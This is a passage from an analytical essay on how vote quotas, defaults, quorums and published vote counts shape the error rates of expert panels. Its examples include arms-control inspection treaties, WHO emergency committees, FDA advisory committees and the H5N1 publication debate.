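The more votes a rule requires, the more often neither side has enough. If the panel of nine needed seven votes to fire and seven to decide against firing, it would reach neither threshold in 26% of cases. The default would decide those cases, and whoever wrote the rule would have chosen that default before anyone saw the evidence. The next table shows the results of keeping the same supermajority but reversing the default.

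| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention starts only if six members vote for it | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| The intervention starts only if seven members vote for it | 0.03% | 26% |
| The intervention starts unless six members vote against it | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| The intervention starts unless seven members vote against it | 26% | 0.03% |

Raising the number of votes needed to start an intervention from six to seven triples the missed alarms. Keeping the quota at seven but reversing the default, so that the intervention starts unless seven members vote against it, makes missed alarms more than 800 times rarer and false alarms more common by the same factor. The effect of a "three-quarters majority" rule therefore depends heavily on what happens when that majority is not reached.

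### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in any other member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 states on the Executive Council, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, so doubt alone about the accusation is not grounds for voting to stop the inspection.

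Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection would not go ahead without enough votes in favour. At least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's council would have to vote for it within 96 hours of the request, according to FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's inspection rules.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
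| Votes needed | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the votes fall short | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not start |
| Smallest group that can prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Smallest group that can make sure it happens | 11 | 30 |

If 40% of each council wanted an inspection and the rest opposed it, inspectors would visit the suspected chemical site but not the suspected test site.

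Most of this protection comes from the default, which lets an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The chemical weapons council decides other matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention. If inspections followed that rule, starting one would take 28 votes, and 14 states could block it. If two thirds were instead required to stop an inspection, the number needed to block it would rise from 14 to 28. Raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters adds only three more.

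The states directly involved don't vote on a challenge inspection. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the council, opponents still need 31 votes but only 39 members can vote, so the inspection proceeds if nine of them don't vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty lets the two states join the discussion "without voting". If this also applies to states that sit on the council, supporters need 30 of the other 49 votes, and 20 members can block the inspection.

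A government's failure to decide in time also has opposite effects in the two councils. A delegate who has received no instructions from their capital within 12 hours in effect supports a challenge inspection, while a delegate still without instructions after 96 hours in effect opposes a test-ban inspection.

### Why the negotiators chose differently

Governments negotiated both treaties at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In both cases, some were more worried about undetected cheating, and others about spying and harassment.

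The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) reports that delegations initially disagreed about the council's role in inspections. Some wanted inspectors to act on any request without asking the council. One group wanted two thirds of the council to approve each inspection, and others thought that only a consensus should be able to refuse one. Under the chairman's compromise, an inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the council voted to stop the request as abusive. The draft also protected the inspected state by, for example, giving it up to 120 hours to prepare and letting it restrict access to sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

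In the test-ban talks, the United States wanted what negotiators called a "red light" rule, under which inspections would go ahead unless a majority of the council voted against them, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The United States argued that a vote to approve would bring politicking and delay while evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries wanted a "green light" rule, with approval by two thirds or three quarters of the council, because they worried that others would use inspections to harass them or to look at military sites. They also had to consider that a request could be based on another country's satellite data or other intelligence.

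Australia and Iran proposed compromises. Australia's default depended on the evidence. If the treaty's own monitoring stations had detected something, the inspection would proceed unless two thirds of the council objected. If the request rested only on a country's own intelligence, two thirds would have to vote in favour. In the formula for the best quota, this treats a signal from the shared network as raising the base rate, so fewer votes are needed to justify acting. Iran would have accepted only requests based on the treaty's network, and would have required a three-quarters vote to stop the first phase.

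The chairman's draft of May 1996 required a simple majority in favour, or 26 of 51 votes. The United States said it could accept that, but China said it could not sign. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths. In August, after talks between China and the United States, the requirement rose to 30 votes, just under three fifths.

The formula for the best quota would not have predicted this outcome. Some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, so a late inspection may find nothing, which is a reason to use the red light. The treaty instead uses the green light and compensates with tight deadlines, such as requiring inspectors to arrive within six days of the request. The two treaties seem to differ more because of what particular governments would sign than because those governments weighed the two errors differently.

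### A default that nobody has used

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The council has therefore never had to apply its rule for stopping one. States have instead asked the organisation for other kinds of missions, in places including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

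States have had opportunities to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the countries that bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, should have requested one instead. The voting rule probably didn't deter them, since eleven sympathetic or undecided council members would have been enough to keep the council from blocking the inspection. But a state that requests an inspection has to disclose the information behind its request, and may have to pay some of the costs if the council finds that it abused the right to make one. It also risks an inspection that finds nothing.

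A lenient default has no effect until someone requests an inspection. If states requested one in only one in ten cases of cheating, the system would miss at least 90% of cases, whatever voting rule the council used.

Reverse voting rules have been used more in other fields. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it took a consensus. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless there is a consensus against it, which the winner can be expected to prevent. Since 2011, the EU has had a similar rule for euro-area countries that break its budget rules. A fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. As with challenge inspections, much depends on whether anyone takes the first step, which here is the Commission's recommendation.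 In 2016 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines that Spain and Portugal faced.

### Absence and abstention

When members are absent, a rule that requires votes to intervene can give a different result from one that requires votes to block intervention. The next table shows how often the panel misses a real danger if it needs five votes to intervene, if it needs more than half of the votes cast, and if it intervenes unless five members object.

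| Members voting | Five votes needed to fire | More than half of votes cast | Fires unless five object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 15% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 34% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 100% | 18% | 0% |

If two of the nine members are absent, the five votes required are 71% of those cast, so a rule that is a simple majority at full attendance becomes stricter than two thirds. With four absent, the vote must be unanimous, and with five absent, the panel cannot trigger the intervention. Under the reverse rule, where the intervention goes ahead unless five members object, absences cause false alarms instead. With six members voting, the panel intervenes in 34% of harmless cases because fewer than five members object. The middle column goes up and down because an even number of voters can tie, and a tie is not a majority.

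Under a majority-of-members rule, an expert who wants to block an intervention without publicly opposing it can abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, abstaining instead helps an inspection go ahead, so a government can support one without openly accusing a neighbour.

The table also assumes that absences are unrelated to the case. In an emergency, the members who know most about the outbreak may be too busy to attend. A body that expects this can count only the votes cast, appoint substitutes, or let members vote remotely.

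### Blocking a decision by staying away

A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. It is meant to stop a handful of members from deciding for everyone, but it also lets members block a decision by staying away.

A quorum rule can let opponents block an intervention by staying away, even when they would lose the vote. Suppose a nine-member panel decides by a majority of those present, with a quorum of seven, and that six members want to trigger the intervention and three don't. If all nine attend, the panel triggers it by six votes to three. If the three opponents stay away, only six members are present, so the panel can't hold a valid vote and the intervention isn't triggered. If just one opponent attends, the quorum is met and the panel triggers the intervention by six votes to one.

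In general, on a panel of n members with a quorum of q, any n − q + 1 members can prevent a vote by staying away. Under this rule, three members can do so, although it would take five to defeat the motion in a full meeting. If the intervention starts unless the panel votes against it, a walkout instead lets the intervention go ahead, so members who want it can stay away to prevent a vote against it.

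A body can relax its requirements at a second meeting. The European Central Bank's Governing Council needs two thirds of its voting members for a quorum, but if too few attend, its president can call an extraordinary meeting that needs no quorum.

Empty seats can have the same effect as a walkout. A country that loses a WTO dispute can appeal, and the ruling can't be adopted until three members of the Appellate Body have heard the case. Appointing new members requires ordinary consensus, which the United States withheld, and by December 2019 the body had fewer than three members. A losing country could then hold up a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. The reverse rule for adopting rulings still applied, but losing countries could easily avoid it because appointments required ordinary consensus.

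### The cost of waiting for agreement

Many bodies that fall short of the required votes try again later. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, model this with a committee that considers one proposal at a time. Members either accept it, which ends the process, or wait for the next one, which they can't choose.

A proposal is worth x + θᵢ to member i, where x is the same for every member and θᵢ is personal and averages zero.

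1. A member votes for a proposal if x + θᵢ is greater than δv, the value of waiting. Here v is what the member expects to gain if the search continues, and δ is the fraction of a payoff that remains after one round of delay.
2. In a large committee, the personal parts average out, so the share of members in favour depends almost entirely on x.
3. If the rule requires a share α of the members, the committee accepts any proposal with x > δv − θ*, where θ* is the personal value that a share α of members exceed.
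4. If members are equally likely to do better or worse than average, θ* is zero under simple majority, and the committee accepts exactly those proposals that are better than waiting. With a higher α, θ* is negative and the committee holds out for too long. With a lower α, θ* is positive and it accepts proposals that are worse than waiting.

In one of their examples, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, θᵢ anywhere from −1 to 1, and each round of delay costs 5% of the payoff. Solving the equations for three rules gives these results:

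| Share of members needed | Lowest x accepted | Average number of rounds | Value to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.46 | 2.6 | 2.07 |
| Half | 2.07 | 4.3 | 2.18 |
| All | 2.69 | 13 | 1.78 |

The committee that requires unanimity chooses the best proposals but takes three times as long as the one that decides by simple majority, and the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of choosing better. In a large committee, a proposal always suits somebody badly, and under unanimity that person must be satisfied too. When a quarter of the members can pass a proposal, people accept poor ones because they fear that a different quarter will soon pass something worse for them.

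The best share of votes to require equals the probability that a given member does better than average out of a proposal, so it is not always one half. If a typical proposal slightly benefits 70% of members and badly hurts the other 30%, the best rule requires 70% in favour, because a lower quota would let the majority pass too many proposals.

These results apply to large committees. In a small one with very patient members, unanimity can be the best rule. Compte and Jehiel also find that unanimity does best in a large committee if members can divide the gains from each proposal freely, because they can then compensate anyone who would lose. More importantly for a trigger body, the members in this model know what each proposal is worth to them and disagree because their interests differ. The model is a better fit for a body choosing which industry to restrict than for one trying to find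 out whether a chemical is toxic.

### Who gives in first

*Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that votes repeatedly on two options until one reaches a supermajority, with delay leaving members worse off. The power to decide then moves from the middle member towards the extremes. Suppose the panel of nine needed six votes either to trigger the intervention or to close the case. If its members were ranked from most to least worried, triggering the intervention would require the sixth member's vote, and closing the case would require the fourth's. The outcome would depend on which of the two gave in first.

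Kwiek points out that simple majority ignores how strongly people feel, while a contest of patience takes it into account. In a trigger body, though, that contest may not be fair, because if nothing happens while the panel is deadlocked, opponents of the intervention already have what they want and can wait. A temporary halt during the deliberations would shift the pressure to compromise onto them.

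A deadline can stop such a contest, but members also use delay to learn. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) studies two factions that must both approve a project and that gradually learn which of them would benefit. They can agree only while they are unsure who that will be, yet they wait too long, and a deadline is often the best remedy. This suggests that a safety body should settle the rules for a shutdown before anyone knows whose plant will have to close.

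Damiano, Li and Suen (2012), in *Optimal Delay in Committees*, find that the prospect of a long enough delay can also encourage members with different preferences to share what they know. But the committee has to commit to the delay, and a body facing a fast-moving danger may not be able to do so credibly.

Suen (2012) shows that under simple majority, even one impatient member can rush the whole group, because both sides compete for that member's vote. A single extremely patient member can keep the group talking indefinitely only if the decision has to be unanimous.

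A high quota can make a committee act sooner. *The option to wait in collective decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) considers an irreversible project that voters can approve now or postpone until they know more. It finds that a supermajority rule can lead to immediate approval where a simple majority would have waited. Waiting is worth less to a member who expects the high quota to block the project later, even if the news is good.

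### Voting again on new evidence

A panel that meets repeatedly can revisit a decision not to intervene, but a decision to intervene may be final. If the panel triggers the intervention with probability x at each meeting, and each meeting considers new, independent evidence, the chance that it does so at least once in m meetings is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, as in the unilateralist's curse. Repeated meetings therefore raise the chance of intervening both when the danger is real and when the case is harmless. The table shows these chances for the panel of nine after one meeting and after a year of monthly meetings.

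| Quota | False alarms, one meeting | Dangers caught, one meeting | False alarms, twelve meetings | Dangers caught, twelve meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6% | 99.7% | 66% | Almost all |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98% | 21% | Almost all |
| 6 | 0.3% | 91% | 3.6% | Almost all |
| 7 | 0.03% | 74% | 0.4% | Almost all |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 13% | 0.0006% | 82% |

With a quota of seven votes, the panel misses a quarter of real dangers at a single meeting but catches 98% of all real dangers by the third, so most of the missed alarms just come late. Raising the quota from a simple majority of five to seven delays the average response to a real danger by about ten days and reduces the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm during the year from 21% to 0.4%.

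A ten-day delay may do little harm in a drug trial but a lot in an epidemic that doubles every week. The calculation also depends on the panel seeing new evidence each month. If it looks at the same report every time, its members will mostly vote as they did before, and repeated votes will add few alarms of either kind. A panel can also do better by combining new evidence with old, as the boards that monitor clinical trials do, than by judging each month separately.

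Rules can limit how often supporters of an intervention can try again. If the test-ban council doesn't approve an inspection, it takes no further action on the request. A state that makes frivolous or abusive requests may have to pay for them or face other penalties.

### Separate quotas for separate steps

Opening an investigation usually does less harm than imposing a restriction, so it makes sense to require fewer votes for it. Suppose missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless restriction, which is 20 times as bad as a needless investigation. Missing a danger is then 2,000 times as bad as a needless investigation. With the usual base rate of 5%, the best quota is three votes to investigate, compared with four to restrict.

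Suppose also that an investigation gives the nine members new evidence, on which each of them is right 90% of the time. If three votes start an investigation and four votes after the investigation impose a restriction, 10,000 cases lead to 2,987 investigations and about 21 needless restrictions, and the panel misses a danger about once in every 50,000 cases. The total harm, including that of the investigations, equals the harm of 189 needless restrictions. With a single vote on the original evidence, the total is equal to 967 needless restrictions even at the best quota. Most of the improvement comes from the better evidence, but collecting it is worthwhile only because the panel doesn't investigate every case.

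The test-ban treaty has a separate rule for each stage of an inspection.

| Decision | Votes needed, of 51 | If the votes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the first progress report, due within 25 days | 26 for stopping | The inspection continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 | 26 in favour | The inspection ends |
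| Overrule the inspectors if they recommend stopping | 34 against stopping | The inspection ends |

Once inspectors are at the site, the inspection continues unless enough council members vote to stop it. An inspection with 26 to 29 supporters on the council could not begin, but it would continue if it had already begun. After the progress report, stopping the inspection takes 26 votes. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the support of 18 members is enough, because the other 33 are one short of the two-thirds majority needed to overrule them.

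If imposing a restriction takes k votes of n and lifting it takes L, keeping the restriction requires the same support as imposing it when k + L = n + 1. For the panel of nine with a quota of four, that means six votes to lift. If five votes were enough, a panel split four to five could impose a restriction one day and lift it the next without anyone changing their mind. If lifting took eight, a restriction that needed four supporters to begin could survive with only two. Making restrictions harder to lift in this way is useful when switching back and forth is expensive, but a body should choose to do so deliberately.

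The European Systemic Risk Board, a group of central bankers and regulators that looks for threats to the EU's financial system, can issue a confidential warning by a simple majority but needs two thirds to make the warning public. A public false alarm does more harm than a confidential one, because savers and investors who read that a market is in danger may rush to leave it. If the panel of nine followed these rules at a base rate of 5%, 190 warnings in 10,000 cases would get exactly five votes and stay confidential. Of those, 33 would concern real dangers, and the authorities would at least have heard about them.

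Abstentions also count differently under the two majorities. A warning needs the votes of more than half of the voting members present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. Publication needs two thirds of the votes cast, which exclude abstentions. If 30 members attend and vote 14 to 6 with 10 abstentions, that split is enough to publish a warning but not to issue one.

### Measures that lapse unless confirmed

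A temporary measure, like the one-week halt described earlier, ends unless enough members vote to keep it. Suppose four votes of the nine can impose a restriction for 30 days, after which the panel votes again on new evidence and needs five votes to continue the restriction. If all nine members attend and are as accurate as before, the panel initially restricts 8.6% of harmless activities and continues the restriction for about 0.2% of all harmless activities. It fails to restrict 0.3% of real dangers at the start and wrongly lets the restriction lapse for another 2%.

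Attendance matters here too, because interest tends to fade after the first alarm. If only six members come to the second meeting, the panel loses 34% of the justified restrictions. If restrictions instead continued unless five members voted to end them, the panel would lose only 0.2% of the justified ones but keep 34% of the needless ones. Letting a restriction lapse unless it is renewed therefore suits cases where a needless restriction does growing harm and its supporters can be relied on to attend. If the danger is severe and the members are busy, it is safer to keep the restriction until its opponents have enough votes to end it.

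A temporary measure can last for years if someone has the power to keep renewing it. WHO's temporary recommendations in a health emergency expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014, and its polio committee met for the forty-fourth time in January 2026.

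## When the panel advises and someone else decides

WHO's polio committee advises on each extension of the emergency, but the Director-General decides. When a panel only advises, the error rates that matter are those of the panel and the official who decides, taken together.

Suppose the panel of nine catches 98% of dangers by simple majority and an official acts on 80% of its alarms. Together they catch 78% of dangers (0.98 × 0.80). If the official also decides whether the panel meets, and convenes it in only 80% of dangerous cases, the share caught falls to 63%.

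In return, the official may filter out false alarms. The next table assumes that the official judges each case independently and, like each panel member, is right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The panel decides | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The official decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both must agree to fire | 0.4% | 22% |
| Either can fire | 22% | 0.4% |

Many officials can overrule the panel in both directions. They do best by treating their own view as one more vote. If danger is present in 5% of cases and a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one, such an official should trigger the intervention when at least five panel members vote for it, or when four do and the official's own evidence also points to danger. The total harm over 10,000 cases then equals that of 630 false alarms, compared with 1,165 if the panel decides by simple majority and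 967 if it requires four votes, its best quota.

The official needs to know how many panel members favoured firing to do this. If the panel reports only whether a majority did, either answer is such strong evidence about the danger that the official's own opinion can't justify going against it. The official then always follows the majority, and the harm returns to 1,165.

### A supermajority that nobody wrote

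An official who minds false alarms more than the panel does will want more votes for intervention than the panel's own rules require. If the danger is real in 5% of cases, an official who thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed danger should wait for seven sincere votes. But the members may know this and change how they vote.

*Voting to persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) models this situation. The members and the official would agree on what to do if they knew the truth. Under uncertainty, the members want to act once danger is more likely than not, while the official requires a higher probability, α. Each member sees a private score and votes. The official, who has not promised to follow any rule, sees every vote and then decides. A quota therefore exists only if the official is willing to follow it after seeing the votes.

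How sure can k votes make the official that a case is dangerous? Suppose each member votes to trigger the intervention when their score is above a cutoff, s. Let f and g be the densities of a member's score in dangerous and harmless cases, respectively, and let F and G be the corresponding probabilities that the score is below s.

1. A member whose score is exactly s is indifferent when pivotal, meaning that k − 1 others vote to fire and the rest don't. The odds of danger implied by the base rate and the others' votes must therefore be g(s)/f(s), which the member's own score exactly cancels.
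2. The official sees the same votes plus this member's vote to fire, which multiplies the odds by (1 − F(s))/(1 − G(s)).
3. The official therefore acts on k votes if

α/(1 − α) ≤ [g(s)/f(s)] · [(1 − F(s))/(1 − G(s))].

When the official waits for more votes, members vote to trigger the intervention on weaker evidence. Reaching the quota then means that more members agree, but each vote tells the official less. Wong and colleagues prove that the first effect is larger if scores vary continuously and meet a condition that bell curves satisfy. In that case, an official who can be persuaded under a quota of k votes can also be persuaded under a quota of k + 1, and if a unanimous vote isn't enough, no voting rule is.

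The next table applies this to the panel of nine, with danger and safety equally likely at the start. It gives the probability of danger when exactly the required number of members vote to fire. "Graded" evidence is the bell-curve score from the earlier examples, and "two-valued" evidence points either to danger or to safety.

| Votes the official waits for | Sincere members | Strategic members, graded evidence | Strategic members, two-valued evidence |
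|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 98% | 83% | 92% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 86% | 89% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 90% | 86% |
| 9 | 99.9996% | 94% | 83% |

An official who thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed danger needs to be 91% sure of the danger before acting. If the panel's nine members vote sincerely, six votes for intervention are enough. If members vote strategically and have graded evidence, the official has to wait for all nine, so the panel in effect faces a unanimity rule even if its charter mentions only a simple majority. An official who needs to be 95% sure would never act on this panel's advice. A larger panel could persuade that official, but only because scores that follow a bell curve can provide very strong evidence. If there is a limit to how strongly a score can point to safety, some officials would never act on a panel's advice, however large the panel.

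With two-valued evidence, by contrast, six votes are the most persuasive, and a unanimous vote is barely more convincing than a bare majority. Wong and colleagues find similar reversals in an example with 21 members and four possible signals, where a quota of 19 can persuade a more reluctant official than a quota of 21. Expert evidence usually comes in many strengths, so the result for graded evidence is probably the better guide. That result may help explain why advisory bodies press for consensus even though unanimity does so badly in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. The working-paper version, *Voting to Persuade* (2022), lists the FDA's advisory committees among the bodies its model could describe.

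### Who decides on a health emergency

Under WHO's procedure, the Director-General assesses information from the affected countries, consults them and seeks the views of an emergency committee, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. The committee also advises on when to end an emergency and on temporary recommendations to countries. An affected country has no veto. If it still disagrees with the Director-General after 48 hours, the Director-General can go ahead, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*.

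The committee's advice is one of five things the Director-General has to consider. In WHO's mpox briefing, Tedros listed the others as the information from countries, the three legal criteria, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with traffic.

### A split committee in January 2020

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is an account by one of the committee's fifteen members. When the committee met on 22 January 2020, its members were divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency, and it advised against declaring one. After China announced new containment measures in Wuhan, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked the committee to meet again the next day. At that meeting, Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases. The members were still divided, and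 the committee again advised against declaring an emergency.

According to WHO's statement, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature". That objection is more about the alarm system than the outbreak, since none of the three legal criteria includes whether an intermediate level of alarm would be more suitable. The committee urged WHO to consider creating an intermediate level.

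The committee met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and 18 other countries had 83 between them. In three of those countries the virus had spread from person to person. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that the members now agreed the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared the emergency.

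It is hard to say how much harm the week's delay did. The outbreak was growing fast, but a declaration helps only if governments act on it, and many did little in February even after WHO had declared the emergency.

### When is a divided committee a "no"?

WHO's emergency committees have treated disagreement in different ways. In January 2020 a divided committee advised against declaring an emergency. In June 2022 eleven members (79%) opposed declaring mpox an emergency and three were in favour, and Tedros said the committee had "resolved by consensus" that it was not one. In July 2022, with a majority of only 60%, the committee did not reach a consensus and gave no advice on whether to declare.

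Whether the Director-General is overruling a divided committee depends on whether the committee counts as having given advice. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that Tedros was not going against the committee's advice in July 2022, because it had not reached a consensus. If the committee had handled its split as the January 2020 committee did, the same declaration would have overruled it.

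The committee's view of the outbreak changed less between June and July than one would expect from the case numbers. In June the members chose nine considerations for reassessing the outbreak. By July only two had changed significantly, according to WHO's report: more countries had reported their first cases, and cases had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. Support for a declaration still rose from three of fourteen members to six of fifteen.

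Tedros could have made both decisions while holding the same view of how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. Suppose the members were right 80% of the time and erred independently, and that danger was as likely as not when WHO convened them. With June's vote of three in favour and eleven against, declaring made sense only if a missed alarm was at least 65,536 times as bad as a false one. With July's vote of six in favour and nine against, it had to be only 64 times as bad. Anyone who put the ratio between those two figures would have declined in June and declared in July, as Tedros did. The true gap was surely narrower, because the members heard the same briefings, and some of those opposed thought a declaration would do harm rather than that the danger was small.

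### A level above instead of a level between

In June 2024 countries amended the health regulations to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", rather than the intermediate one. *To tier or not to tier* reports that critics called this "a change that made no changes". The paper defends the new level and argues that an intermediate one would not have been feasible.

The critics have a point about the panel's incentives. A false alarm at an intermediate level would do less harm, so declaring that level could require fewer votes, just as opening an investigation needs fewer votes than imposing a restriction. Members who found the existing alarm too drastic in January 2020 could have voted for the intermediate level instead. A higher level doesn't help such members unless it makes the ordinary emergency seem less drastic by comparison.

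Tedros used the new classification in the Ebola outbreak of May 2026. He declared an emergency before convening a committee, and determined that it was not a pandemic emergency. The committee then agreed on both points, China Daily (2026) reported. It met again on 18 August, and six days later Tedros kept the classification on the committee's advice, according to WHO (2026).

A committee that meets after the declaration finds it harder to object. Objecting would mean asking the Director-General to withdraw a public alarm within days, which would embarrass WHO and confuse governments. The committee's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement given beforehand, though acting first did save two days.

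The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) can declare its own continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a way for Africa to rely less on WHO's procedure. Africa CDC used it for mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO declared its second mpox emergency. Two bodies that can each declare an emergency miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms than either would alone, although these two rely on much the same outbreak reports.

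### How consistently committees apply the criteria

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine events, including outbreaks of Ebola, Zika, yellow fever and polio. They recorded which of the three legal criteria each statement relied on and how it explained the decision. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not say which ones an outbreak had met.

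Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein later read 101 statements for *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*. They found that committees had explained themselves more fully since the pandemic, but the researchers still called for a standard interpretation of the criteria.

These studies examine the reasons committees give, not the accuracy of their decisions. A committee can reach the right answer and explain it badly, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. But inconsistency would be harmful if it extended to the decisions themselves. Suppose the panel of nine used a quota of four in half its cases and six in the other half, with no pattern. If 5% of cases warranted intervention and missing one did 100 times the harm of a false alarm, the total harm in 10,000 cases would equal that of 2,639 false alarms. That is more than twice the harm under a constant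 quota of five, although the average quota is the same.

### Whether to publish the count

WHO's written report on the July 2022 meeting sets out the arguments on both sides but doesn't give the vote count. The public learned the count because a reporter asked for it and Tedros gave it aloud. Fortune (2022) then reversed the numbers, reporting nine in favour and six against. Including the count in the written report would have made that mistake less likely.

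The vote count can also help governments decide how to respond to a declaration, since a vote of fourteen to one should influence them more than a vote of eight to seven. Publishing the vote lets outsiders see when an official departs from the advice, which makes good advice harder to ignore quietly. Wong and colleagues cite a model by Levit and Malenko in which advice gets through more easily if the decision maker risks punishment for rejecting a proposal that is good for the committee.

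However, publishing a split vote can weaken the panel's warning. A government that doesn't want to act can point out that most of the experts opposed issuing it.

Publishing names as well as totals could also discourage members from warning, because they may fear blame for a needless warning, as the participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies did. If members of the panel of nine who had evidence of danger kept quiet a quarter of the time, a simple majority would miss 27% of dangers instead of 2%.

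Even the official may be better off not seeing how each member voted, a possibility that Gradwohl and Feddersen studied in 2018. In the example with graded evidence and even prior odds of danger, the official needs to be 91% sure before acting. If the panel reports only that a majority favours intervening, danger is 98% likely, so the official acts. The result is false alarms in 2% of harmless cases and misses in 2% of dangerous ones. If the official sees every vote, they have to require nine votes instead of five. The members then change how they vote, and the rates rise to 6% for false alarms and 9% for misses. By the official's own weighting of the two errors, that is about three times as much harm.

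A vote count therefore helps an official who weighs false alarms against missed dangers much as the panel does, but it can hurt one who is far more reluctant to act. For most bodies, publishing totals without names looks like the best compromise. Publishing separate totals for whether the danger is real and whether to act would be even more informative.

### The FDA and its committees

The FDA's advisory committees vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with what the agency did. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) looked at recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of them. In three quarters of the disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

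Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved drugs after 97% of votes in favour but withheld approval after only 67% of votes against. By that count, when the agency disagreed with its committees, it was usually more lenient. The two studies cover different years and kinds of recommendation. Timing may matter too. If the agency turns down a drug and approves it two years later on better data, the case can count as agreement or disagreement depending on when the researcher stops looking.

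If withholding approval is the intervention, the later figures show how departures could affect a panel's error rates. Suppose the panel of nine votes against 98% of useless drugs and 2% of effective ones, and the agency departs from its votes at the rates Daval and colleagues found, regardless of which drugs work. The agency would then turn down only 66% of the useless drugs and 4% of the effective ones, so both error rates would rise. Departures can improve on the panel only if the agency knows something the panel doesn't, or has good reason to weigh the errors differently. The FDA often knows more, since its staff analyse the trial data in detail and can wait for further results.

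The best-known recent case of the FDA departing from its committee's advice is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced plaques in the brain, and three committee members resigned. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024, in large part because of poor sales, so its withdrawal doesn't settle whether the committee was right about the science.

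### The bird flu papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on research that others could misuse. In late 2011 it considered two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

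In this case, recommending a restriction counts as triggering the intervention. The advice then went to the government, which could only ask the journals to comply. The journals held the papers back while the debate continued. In February 2012, a group of experts convened by WHO instead favoured publishing both papers in full.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The government accepted the advice, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

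Some of the evidence had changed. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it, which many readers of the first version had not understood. Board members also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains in birds. And the original recommendation had proved hard to carry out, because nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them.

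One board member, Michael Osterholm, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, objected to how the government had run the meeting. In a letter that soon leaked, he complained that the agenda and choice of speakers favoured publication, and that the board had not heard from enough disinterested experts.

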